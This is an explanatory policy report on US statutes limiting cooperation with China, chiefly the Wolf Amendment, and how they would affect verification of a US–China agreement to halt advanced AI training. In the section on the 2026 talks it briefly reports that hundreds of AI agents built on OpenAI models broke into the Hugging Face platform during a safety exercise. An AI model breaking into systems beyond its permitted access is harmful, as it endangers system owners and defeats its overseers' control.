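# US laws that limit scientific and technical cooperation with China, and what they would mean for an agreement to halt advanced AI

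## What a halt agreement would ask for, and the kinds of law that stand in the way

United States law limits what federal agencies, universities and companies may do with Chinese counterparts in science and technology. Congress and successive presidents built up these limits piecemeal over several decades, out of concern about stolen technology and the growth of China's armed forces. One law stops an agency from spending money on joint work, another requires a company to get a licence before it ships a chip, and another closes weapons laboratories to Chinese visitors. Hardly any of the people who wrote these laws had an arms-control agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) in mind.

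Under a halt agreement, the United States and China would stop developing AI beyond a set limit and let each other check that they have stopped. US laws on cooperation with China matter most for this checking, usually called verification. Washington would need new domestic rules to stop its own companies from training larger models, but that would not require working with Chinese engineers. Verification would require American officials and scientists to meet Chinese ones, show them equipment and records, and perhaps work beside them for years.

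### What the proposals contain

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers regard AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would form the first Executive Council and then draw in, or put pressure on, everyone else. They start with these two countries because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they estimate it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

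The draft's central rule limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into making a model. It prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs need neither. By the figures Scher and colleagues use, the ceiling is low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training of some existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could still use models that already exist.

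Governments can check a rule like this because training at that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary AI servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspections would reach beyond giant data centres to smaller firms and quite possibly university departments.

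The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say they dislike but consider necessary. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and would then fall below the monitoring threshold. To verify the research restrictions, the draft relies more on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and intelligence work than on monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

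The technical side has its own literature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is a study of how states could check rules on large-scale AI, and it sorts the methods into six layers, some on the chip, some on equipment around the chip and some that depend on personnel. A few of the methods need a word of explanation:

- A network tap is a device on a data cable that copies passing traffic, from which an inspector can try to tell what kind of work the chips are doing.
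- In partial re-execution, the operator declares a computing job, and the inspector runs a slice of it again on a trusted machine and compares the results.
- Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, which give a rough account of how much computation is going on in a building.

The layers matter because a cheat who defeats one method may still be caught by another. But the study also has a chapter on open problems, and Scher and colleagues say remote checks on chips are at an early stage. They therefore expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the hardware for the first years.

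### Five tasks

Put together, these proposals come down to five things that Americans and Chinese would have to do with each other.

1. Talks and incident notices. Officials meet, explain how each side sees the risks, and warn each other when an AI system has done something dangerous. This takes staff, travel, a secure line and an agreed idea of what deserves a warning, but very little technology has to change hands.
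2. Declarations of chips and data centres. Each government tells the other how many advanced chips it has, where they are and who runs them. Washington would first have to collect this from companies, which treat much of it as a trade secret, and some of the chips will be doing military or intelligence work.
3. On-site inspection. Chinese inspectors enter American data centres and American inspectors enter Chinese ones, on a schedule or at short notice. They look at the hardware and the records, and they may question the staff.
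4. Monitoring equipment that both sides trust. Someone has to attach sensors, taps or special chips to the machines under watch. Each side will want proof that the other has not rigged the devices to give false readings or to steal data, so engineers from both countries would have to take the designs apart together, and might have to buy parts from each other.
5. Shared safety research. Among the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), with successes going back years. Two governments that must both accept that evidence have good reason to let their scientists produce it, or at least test it, together.

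Items further down the list involve sharing more sensitive knowledge. They are not always legally harder, because a ban on spending can stop even a meeting where nobody discloses anything.

### Statutes, regulations, riders and executive orders

How hard a legal obstacle is to remove depends largely on who made it. Congress makes a statute: both chambers pass it and the President signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. It stays in force until Congress changes it or a date in the text ends it. If a President finds a statute inconvenient in a negotiation, he can use whatever exceptions Congress wrote into it, or ask Congress for a new one. (He may also argue that it intrudes on his constitutional powers.)

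A regulation is a rule that a federal agency writes under authority from a statute. It binds the public as a statute does, but the agency can rewrite it. Rewriting one usually takes months because most agencies must first publish a proposal and take public comments. Export control rules are largely exempt from that procedure and can change within days.

An appropriations rider is a condition that Congress places in a yearly spending law. It has the full force of statute while it is in effect, but it expires with the funding unless Congress enacts it again. In practice, riders often last longer than a year, because committees tend to copy last year's text into the new bill. When Congress fails to pass a new bill in time, the stopgap law that funds the government normally extends the old conditions.

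An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. The President can issue one quickly, and he or a successor can revoke it just as quickly. It must rest on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has granted, and it cannot cancel a statute. An agreement with China might change how some of these kinds of law relate to one another, depending on the legal form the President gave it.

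### Five kinds of bar

American law uses all four instruments against cooperation with China, and the resulting restrictions fall into five kinds.

A spending bar forbids an agency to use its funds for some activity with China. It binds the agencies named in the spending law and anyone they would fund to carry out that activity. It does not apply to companies or universities that use their own money. Congress can lift a spending bar by removing or rewriting the text, and some bars let the agency proceed once it certifies to Congress that the work meets certain conditions. The best-known example is the Wolf Amendment, which since 2011 has restricted bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Spending bars mainly affect talks and research, since both need officials' time and government money.

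Bars on transfer, by contrast, forbid a transfer unless the government issues a licence for it. They bind companies, universities and private individuals, and they still apply to American goods and technology held by foreign firms abroad. An engineer can export a controlled design by e-mailing it abroad or, under the doctrine of deemed exports, by showing it to a Chinese citizen in California. The Commerce Department licenses most civilian technology, and the State Department licenses most weapons.

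Officials can quickly tighten or loosen this kind of bar, because they decide on licences and write the rules behind them. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The department wanted to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in data centres there. The rule exempted companies headquartered in the United States and took effect three days later. Chinese buyers could still get Nvidia's H200, a less advanced AI chip, under licence, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

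Scher and colleagues want members of a halt agreement to use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against countries that stay outside it. The United States would therefore need to keep its controls but change them to accommodate China, one of their main current targets.

Under a bar on access, Congress or an agency closes a place or a kind of meeting to some or all people from China. The relevant laws apply mostly to the Secretary of Defense, who runs the military exchanges, and the Secretary of Energy, who runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Where Congress has allowed a waiver (permission to do what the law otherwise forbids), it has generally left the decision to the secretary concerned. Most of these laws don't cover commercial data centres. They would cause problems for inspection where advanced chips are used for government work, or where verification needs the skills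 of people inside the weapons laboratories.

Purchase bans forbid federal agencies to buy equipment from particular Chinese companies or brands. The terms of government contracts extend these bans to contractors, who may have to keep such equipment out of their own systems. Some bans let the head of an agency, or the Director of National Intelligence, grant a waiver. The bans pose an obvious problem for monitoring devices, because Beijing might insist on Chinese-made sensors in American data centres, and the companies that own those data centres are quite likely to have federal customers.

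The last kind of law restricts outbound investment. It forbids US persons to put money into certain Chinese technology businesses, including AI developers, and requires them to report other deals. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, companies under US law and anyone physically in the country. President Biden started the programme by executive order in 2023 and Congress later wrote it into statute, so a new order alone could no longer end it. The Treasury can exempt a transaction that it finds to be in the national interest. The rules will rarely apply to the first four tasks, since an inspection is not an investment, but they could apply if safety research took the form of a jointly owned laboratory or company.

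### The talks of 2026

So far, the two governments have begun on the first of the five tasks. Their teams discussed AI on the weekend before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it their first AI dialogue. Bessent led the American team. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

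When the visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two texts, which are almost the same sentence by sentence. However, the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" that will next meet "in November 2026".

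President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry was cooler, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. *Urgent* (2026), the report of the deal by China's state news agency, Xinhua, kept to "artificial intelligence".

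The wording matters because the two governments disagree about what the dialogue is for. In Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman describes it as a pathway towards global governance of AI, with the United Nations in a central role. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, as Stan reported, and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A halt agreement with a council, thresholds and inspectors is hard to describe as anything other than global governance, so this disagreement is about the basic nature of such an agreement.

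The two sides also did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Specialists who spoke to the US government broadcaster VOA suggested examples. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. This had already happened in July, when hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report such events, since officials cannot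 use the channel for an incident they have not heard about.

On 10 November Bessent said the US and China would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".

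The public learned little more than that. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. None of these accounts mentions an agreed definition of an incident or any exchange of testing methods. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

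### Whether talks can lead to verification

Those who think the talks worthwhile mostly have modest goals for them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could support later ones. Scher and colleagues, who admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, likewise propose to start with confidence-building and transparency. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more sceptical. He accepted that dialogue could build some confidence, but suspected that the September results were already close to the most the relationship would allow, since China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

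David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, took a similar view in May. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he said talks with China were worth exploring, especially to keep dangerous models away from rogue actors, but he expected limited results because each country still has to protect itself against the other.

A more serious objection to a halt, which Sacks did not make in that interview, is that nobody could verify Chinese compliance. If that is right, the United States would stop, China might not, and Washington would find out too late. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration and want intelligence agencies to search for undeclared stocks. They also concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American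 lead. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That answers the point about trust, but whether the brakes would work depends on equipment and inspection routines that are still mostly proposals.

The objection that neither government could verify a halt is correct today. Whether it remains correct depends partly on engineering, and the two countries could learn a good deal from a small trial, with one data centre in each country and observers from the other. The American organisers might need an export licence for the technical data that the Chinese observers saw. If the American data centre had federal customers, they would also have to check the purchase bans before anyone installed a Chinese-made sensor.

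## The Wolf Amendment on NASA and White House science staff

US and Chinese officials would have to meet to plan even a trial in which each country's observers inspect one data centre. The Wolf Amendment forbids staff of NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to spend public money on such a meeting unless an exception applies. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, wrote the rule in 2011, when he chaired the House subcommittee that sets NASA's budget. Congress has renewed it every year since, under majorities of both parties. NASA would probably play a small part in a halt on AI, but OSTP advises the President on AI, and the rule treats the two almost alike.

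### What the text forbids

The fiscal year 2026 version is section 526 of the spending act for commerce, justice and science, whose text appears in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). The House passed the bill 397 to 28 on 8 January 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *美眾院通過法案 禁售中戰略儲油、官員赴中需通報* (2026), and it became law later that month. The margin is weak evidence of support for the rider, because the rider is only a few short paragraphs in a very long bill.

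Under the main prohibition, NASA and OSTP may not use money from the act to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute a bilateral policy, program, order, or contract" for working with China or a Chinese-owned company. The first three verbs cover internal preparation, so an OSTP lawyer who drafts terms for a joint testing programme may break the rule before anyone has spoken to a Chinese official. Even if the drafting costs nothing extra, it uses money from the act because the act funds her salary.

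The prohibition applies only to cooperating "bilaterally", a word Congress did not define. NASA has published guidance on what it means, and *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, a May 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, describes that guidance at length. NASA treats a scientific paper as bilateral if all its authors come from American and Chinese institutions. If a German university also contributes an author, the paper may count as multilateral, and NASA money may support it. NASA-funded scientists may attend large international conferences, even in China, and talk about their work there, as long as the talk doesn't become collaboration. They may download data that a Chinese institute has published, but may not sign an agreement with the institute to obtain data.

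Section 526 doesn't define "China" either. NASA's guidance interprets the term to include Chinese universities. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), points out that the statute doesn't directly support this reading, and that NASA first added it to its handbook for grant applicants in February 2021. The guidance applies to a person's institution rather than her citizenship, so a Chinese citizen may work on a NASA grant if she has no affiliation with a Chinese state institution.

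The rule applies to universities because NASA includes it in its grant terms. An applicant must promise not to work bilaterally with China or a Chinese-owned company, directly or through a partner on the grant, even if no money changes hands. A university that makes this promise falsely risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

Section 526 also bans using the act's money to host "official Chinese visitors" at facilities "belonging to or utilized by NASA". This ban applies to every agency the act funds, including the Commerce Department. Commerce could not pay for a Chinese official's tour of a NASA centre, but it could invite the official to its own headquarters.

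Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so new money comes under whatever law Congress passes for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for that year on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, 2026). Hal Rogers, who chairs the subcommittee responsible, said the bill would protect American technology and keep the country's competitive edge over China, which suggests little appetite for dropping the rule. But the committee's bill is not law, and if Congress is late, the rule continues only through stopgap laws, as it did for all of fiscal 2025. Even if a later act left the rule out, it would still apply to money from the 2026 act, and NASA normally has two years to commit most of its funds.

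### How the exception works

NASA or OSTP can lawfully work with China if Congress specifically authorises the activity in a law enacted after the spending act. A statute approving a halt agreement could include this authorisation in one sentence, but a sole executive agreement could not provide it, because the President makes such agreements without Congress.

Without a new law, the agency has to certify the activity. Under section 526 this involves four steps.

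1. The agency writes a description of the activity, with its purpose, agenda, major participants, location and timing.
2. It consults the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).
3. It certifies that there is "no risk" of China or a Chinese-owned company obtaining, through the activity, any technology or information that matters for American security or the American economy. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.
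4. It sends the certification to the Appropriations Committees of both chambers, and to the FBI, at least 30 days before the activity.

Under the current text, NASA or OSTP certifies the absence of risk and need only consult the FBI. The FBI has no formal veto, though few agency heads would want to sign a certification over its written objection. People often misdescribe this role. Wolf, in his foreword to the Select Committee's report, recalls a requirement that the FBI itself certify the absence of risk. The committee's staff and the Washington Examiner editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* repeat the claim.

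Congress does not have to approve the activity either. The committees receive a notice and can let the 30 days pass without replying. They still have influence because they will decide the agency's funding for the following year and may hold a meeting they disliked against it.

The hardest requirement to meet is the finding of "no risk". An official weighing an ordinary export licence can accept a small danger in return for a large benefit, but section 526 does not allow that trade-off. Almost any serious conversation about advanced AI touches on information with economic or security implications, so a cautious lawyer could find some risk in most agendas. The finding concerns only what might pass to China, so American officials can receive Chinese information more safely than they can give their own, although their questions may reveal what the US government does not know.

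The finding on human rights is easier to handle because it depends on determinations the United States has already made, such as those behind its sanctions on officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The agency can check the list of participants against those determinations. A problem could arise if Beijing appointed an official named in one to lead its delegation.

NASA told the Select Committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had made fewer than 50 certifications to date, for conferences, bilateral meetings and some cooperation in science and aeronautics. That is about three a year over 15 years.

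### Four cases

NASA has sometimes barred people whom the amendment did not cover. In autumn 2013 its Ames Research Center in California turned away Chinese scientists who had registered for a conference on Kepler, a space telescope that searched for planets around other stars. Managers at Ames were applying both the amendment and a temporary NASA security freeze on visitors from China and several other countries. Several American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf then wrote to NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, that the law restricted dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and did not cover individual Chinese nationals unless they came as official representatives. NASA reversed the decision before the conference opened.

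The exchange of Mars data in early 2021 is more encouraging for anyone who wants the two countries to share safety information. China's Tianwen-1 had just joined several other spacecraft in orbit around Mars, and NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged data on the spacecraft's orbits so that each could check for possible collisions. NASA described this as a limited exchange in line with normal practice among satellite operators, and it made similar arrangements with the European, Indian and Emirati agencies. The exchange made both sides safer while revealing little about their technology. The comparison with AI is limited because nobody can predict AI incidents weeks ahead, as engineers can with orbits.

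In late 2023 NASA used the certification procedure to notify Congress that it intended to let researchers on its grants apply for Chinese lunar samples. The usual prohibition stayed in place for everything else. China's Chang'e-5 mission had brought back about 1.7 kilograms of rock and soil in December 2020, and China later invited foreign scientists to apply for some of it. In April 2025 the Chinese space agency named Brown University and Stony Brook University among the foreign institutions that would borrow samples. A "no risk" finding was relatively easy to justify in this case because the valuable material was coming to the United States.

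In September 2025 NASA again went well beyond the amendment by cutting off Chinese nationals, including those with valid US visas, from its buildings, networks and materials. It called this an internal measure to protect its work. Nothing in section 526 required it, and under NASA's own guidance on the amendment, nationality is not the test. But an agency may set stricter security rules than Congress requires, so even if Congress repealed or waived the Wolf Amendment for a halt agreement, NASA could still keep Chinese nationals out.

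### The committee's study of NASA-funded papers

The Select Committee's report grew out of a 2024 paper that credited NASA funding and listed only Stanford and Chinese co-authors. On 12 February 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Charles Grassley, wrote to NASA about the paper. They also asked the FBI how many waivers anyone had requested since 2015, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*.

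For the wider study, the committee's staff searched Dimensions, a commercial database of research publications, for papers that mentioned NASA in their funding acknowledgements and whose authors all worked in the United States or China. They read the author lists to confirm that each collaboration was bilateral. They kept papers that cited a NASA grant number or acknowledged NASA funding for the research, and dropped those that had only used NASA data. They also left out papers with extremely long author lists.

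The search found more than 2,000 publications over ten years, some of which had only used open NASA data. Among them the committee identified "hundreds" of what it calls legitimate and potential violations. Several of its examples are about AI or close to it:

- Researchers at Michigan State University and Sun Yat-sen University wrote a 2025 paper on machine learning with support from NASA and from both countries' national science foundations.
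- A 2025 paper on robot swarms had authors from Marshall University and Peking University, and credited NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.
- Another 2025 paper, on algorithms for making decisions in sequence, included authors from the University of Texas at Austin and from Beihang University, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2001 over work on rockets and drones.

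Two of the examples involve NASA's own staff. A researcher at NASA headquarters co-wrote a 2026 paper on satellite images with colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of Hong Kong, and a scientist at the Goddard Space Flight Center had a Chinese co-author from Harbin Institute of Technology on a 2020 paper about plasmas.

The committee compares these hundreds of papers with NASA's fewer than 50 certifications and argues that much cooperation must have gone ahead without the required paperwork. The comparison is weaker than it seems because NASA's reported certifications include conferences and official meetings, and one certification can cover many people, as the one for the lunar samples did. The paper count also covers the work of university scientists, most of whom probably never thought to request certification. Still, the gap shows that the exception has played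 almost no part in ordinary research.

It is also hard to tell from a paper's acknowledgements what a grant paid for. The committee says a paper that credits NASA and has only American and Chinese authors creates a "strong presumption" that the grant covered the work. Ropes & Gray object that the study overlooks some common situations. A postdoctoral researcher might do all the work in the United States, take a job in China before the paper comes out, and list both addresses. Or a professor might spend half her time on a NASA grant and half on a separately funded project with Chinese colleagues.

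The firm also notes that the committee calls NASA's guidance clear while listing several grey areas that it wants NASA to clarify. One is the status of the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, a joint venture with a British university that operates under Chinese law. Another is a radar paper by researchers in Houston and at a Chinese defence laboratory, who used public data from Japan's space agency. The committee doubts that using Japanese data made this a multilateral project, and its doubt seems justified.

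The study makes a good case that NASA should have been reading the papers it funded. It doesn't establish that hundreds of breaches occurred, and the committee mostly calls them potential breaches. The evidence is stronger where someone has examined the grant files. After the February letter, NASA reviewed the award behind the Stanford paper, which it had made to Arizona State University with Stanford as a partner. According to the committee, NASA concluded that the universities' repeated assurances of no Chinese collaboration appeared to be false. In December 2024, the Justice Department settled an earlier case over allegations that the University of Delaware had caused NASA to break the rule by failing to disclose a professor's ties to the Chinese government.

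Most of what is known about NASA's response comes from the House Select Committee on China. In its *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), Moolenaar said the agency had cooperated, accepted that it needed to improve and taken concrete steps. The report credits NASA with a new research security office, screening software and revised grant terms.

The committee also lists objections it hears from universities in order to rebut them. Researchers say that a shared byline need not mean close collaboration, that basic research ends up in public journals anyway, that the United States gains more from these relationships than China does, and that scrutiny falls unfairly on scientists of Chinese descent. The committee responds to the first objection that anyone who deserves to be an author must have contributed ideas, so naming someone who didn't is itself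 misconduct. This is a fair answer about authorship, but it doesn't settle whether the NASA grant paid for that person's share of the work.

The committee wants NASA's inspector general and the Justice Department to investigate together, and NASA to bar universities that repeatedly break the rule from federal awards for at least a year. It also backs a bill that would forbid work with blacklisted Chinese entities under any federal research grant. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects much more enforcement. An OSTP lawyer advising on a proposed meeting with Chinese scientists will presumably take this pressure for enforcement into account.

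### Keeping the rule or repealing it

Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* summarises a late 2025 debate on repealing the amendment, held by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, and George Washington University's Space Policy Institute. Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies argued for keeping it. He said Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union in space is a poor precedent because China values transparency less than the Soviet Union did. He also cited Chinese hacking, asking who would take their own laptop or phone to a meeting in China, and the military's involvement in the Chinese space programme, including at leading universities.

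Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council argued for repeal. He called the amendment redundant because the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons exports, already protect sensitive technology. He said the amendment no longer fits how the two economies operate, since American companies such as Apple, Tesla and Nvidia work with China. He also argued that small scientific projects could open diplomatic conversations at a tense time, but that under the amendment even a small project needs a major change of policy.

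Hart is only partly right that the Wolf Amendment is redundant. Export controls restrict particular goods and technical data, while the amendment restricts cooperation itself, including meetings where nobody discloses anything controlled. Its supporters want this broader reach because they think a long series of harmless meetings builds personal ties and gives away know-how that licensing officers never see. The Select Committee adds that the exchange is lopsided, since China benefits from open research abroad while restricting foreign access to its own largest database of academic papers.

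For AI, the main question is whether small early contacts are worth their risks. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to begin with confidence-building, and requiring a finding of "no risk" before each contact slows this down. Cheng's doubts about Chinese transparency count against arrangements in which American officials would have to rely on what China chose to show them, but not obviously against these early contacts. Inspections exist because neither side takes the other's word, and engineers can only develop inspection methods by trying them out on each other.

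Payload says that the amendment has completely stalled talks on cooperation between the two space agencies. The Mars exchange and NASA's certifications suggest this claim is too strong. Payload also found no sign of a repeal debate in Congress, where the leaders of the space committees in both chambers support the rule.

Representative Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, sponsored H.R. 4360, the Frank Wolf Space Security Act, to make the amendment permanent. According to the legislative tracker PRIA's page on the bill, it would keep the prohibition, the hosting ban and both exceptions, and extend the restrictions to the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy. Certifications would also go to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would cover federal funds in general, so the restrictions would not depend on a clause in each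 year's spending act.

In May 2026 the tracker still listed the bill as introduced, with no cosponsors. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Adding the Space Council would hardly affect AI talks, but making the rule permanent would, because opponents would then need to pass a repeal.

### What the rule would do to AI talks

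Suppose Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, wanted to join the next round of the US–China AI dialogue. The dialogue is a bilateral programme, so his office would have to certify his participation unless Congress had authorised it in a later law. For a session alongside the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the committees would have needed the agenda and the list of major participants by 20 October, but diplomats often settle such details in the last few days before a meeting.

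The subject of the talks would matter as much as the date. If Kratsios kept to published American policy and listened to the Chinese account of the risks, his lawyers could plausibly find no risk of a damaging transfer. They would have more trouble with the exchange on model testing that Bessent announced in November, because a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack contains information about cyberattacks. OSTP could hardly staff the incident channel at all, because it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, and a warning to Beijing about a runaway AI agent could not wait that long.

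Kratsios could attend a G20 session on AI with Chinese ministers present without any certification. If he then met one of those ministers alone to coordinate policy, the rule would apply. This distinction between multilateral and bilateral meetings might help a halt agreement. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form a council first and bring in other countries later. If several other countries joined at the start and did real work, OSTP could argue that the council was multilateral. The Select Committee would probably object to a third member included only for appearances, as it did to the Japanese satellite data.

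Officials from the Commerce or State Departments could do the same work without certifying anything under section 526. A different act funds the State Department. The act that funds NASA also funds Commerce, but its main prohibition names only NASA and OSTP. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models and knows more about the practical side than OSTP's small staff. Section 532 of the act places a mild burden on Commerce, which must send the Appropriations Committees a quarterly report on its employees' official travel to China and the purpose of each trip. The rule also doesn't cover the Treasury, which has led the talks so far.

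The President can therefore avoid most of the Wolf Amendment's restrictions by choosing who goes to the meeting. But his science office, OSTP, may have to stay out of the preparations as well, because on a literal reading, OSTP staff who help Commerce plan a bilateral AI policy are using OSTP's money to "plan" one. In 2011, OSTP met with Chinese officials despite the rule because the executive branch believed that Congress could not forbid such meetings.

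The hosting ban could cause trouble once inspectors begin to visit data centres. It covers facilities "utilized by" NASA, and NASA keeps large archives of Earth observations on rented commercial cloud servers. If one of those data centres also held AI chips under a halt agreement, Commerce officials who arranged a visit by Chinese government inspectors might be using the act's money to host official visitors at a facility that NASA uses. Congress was surely thinking of places like Ames and Goddard, and a lawyer could argue for a narrower reading. But if the ban applied, Commerce would need NASA or OSTP, the only bodies that can certify an exception, to do so 30 days before the visit, which would make inspections at short notice impossible.

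## Whether Congress can forbid talks with China

In 2011 the Justice Department advised OSTP that it could disregard much of the Wolf Amendment, because Congress cannot stop the President from conducting diplomacy through the people he chooses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that OSTP had broken the law by spending roughly $3,500 on a few days of talks with China. If the Justice Department is right, OSTP's director could join the AI dialogue without certifying anything, and his staff could answer the incident channel without giving Congress 30 days' notice.

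### The meetings of May 2011

OSTP had dealt with Chinese officials for decades under a 1979 agreement on science and technology, coordinating the American side of joint work on subjects such as farming, energy and nuclear safety. In January 2011 its director, John Holdren, signed a protocol that extended the agreement to April 2016. On 15 April 2011 President Obama signed the spending act that contained Wolf's first version of the rider. That version had no certification procedure, so OSTP could work bilaterally with China only if Congress passed a later law specifically allowing it.

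Three weeks later, on 6 May, Holdren met China's science minister in Washington for a dialogue on innovation policy. OSTP said it wanted to persuade China to drop discriminatory rules on government purchasing and intellectual property. On 8 May OSTP hosted a dinner for the Chinese guests. Over the next two days Holdren spoke several times at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a much larger meeting that the Secretaries of State and the Treasury chaired for the United States. The $3,500 covered the dinner and the time of nine employees.

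Wolf asked GAO for a legal opinion on 11 May, the day after the meetings ended. OSTP replied that the rider was unconstitutional when applied to diplomacy, but did not deny that the rider's wording covered what it had done. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other agencies customarily treat as binding, set out this defence on 19 September in *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011).

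On 11 October GAO concluded, in opinion B-321982, that OSTP had violated both the rider and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. Armstrong (2011) presented GAO's reasoning to a House subcommittee hearing on 2 November, in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Wolf told the hearing that Holdren had "defied the legislation", according to The Washington Times (2011).

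The two opinions mostly address different questions. GAO presumes that a statute is valid until a court rules otherwise, and it declined to judge whether this one was constitutional. The Justice Department dealt almost entirely with that question. Both could therefore be right, if OSTP spent money in a way the statute prohibited but Congress had no power to prohibit it.

### The Justice Department's argument and the replies

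The Justice Department reasons that the President alone conducts diplomacy, that this power includes choosing who represents him, and that Congress cannot use a funding condition to take away a power it could not take away directly.

The department based its claim that the President alone controls diplomacy on long practice and on the constitutional clauses that let him make treaties, appoint ambassadors and receive foreign ones. It inferred that he alone decides when American officials talk to a foreign government, what they talk about and what they try to achieve. It treated a meeting with Chinese experts about the nuclear accident then under way in Japan as typical diplomacy. Much of its support came from the executive branch itself, through the department's own earlier opinions and presidents' objections to bills.

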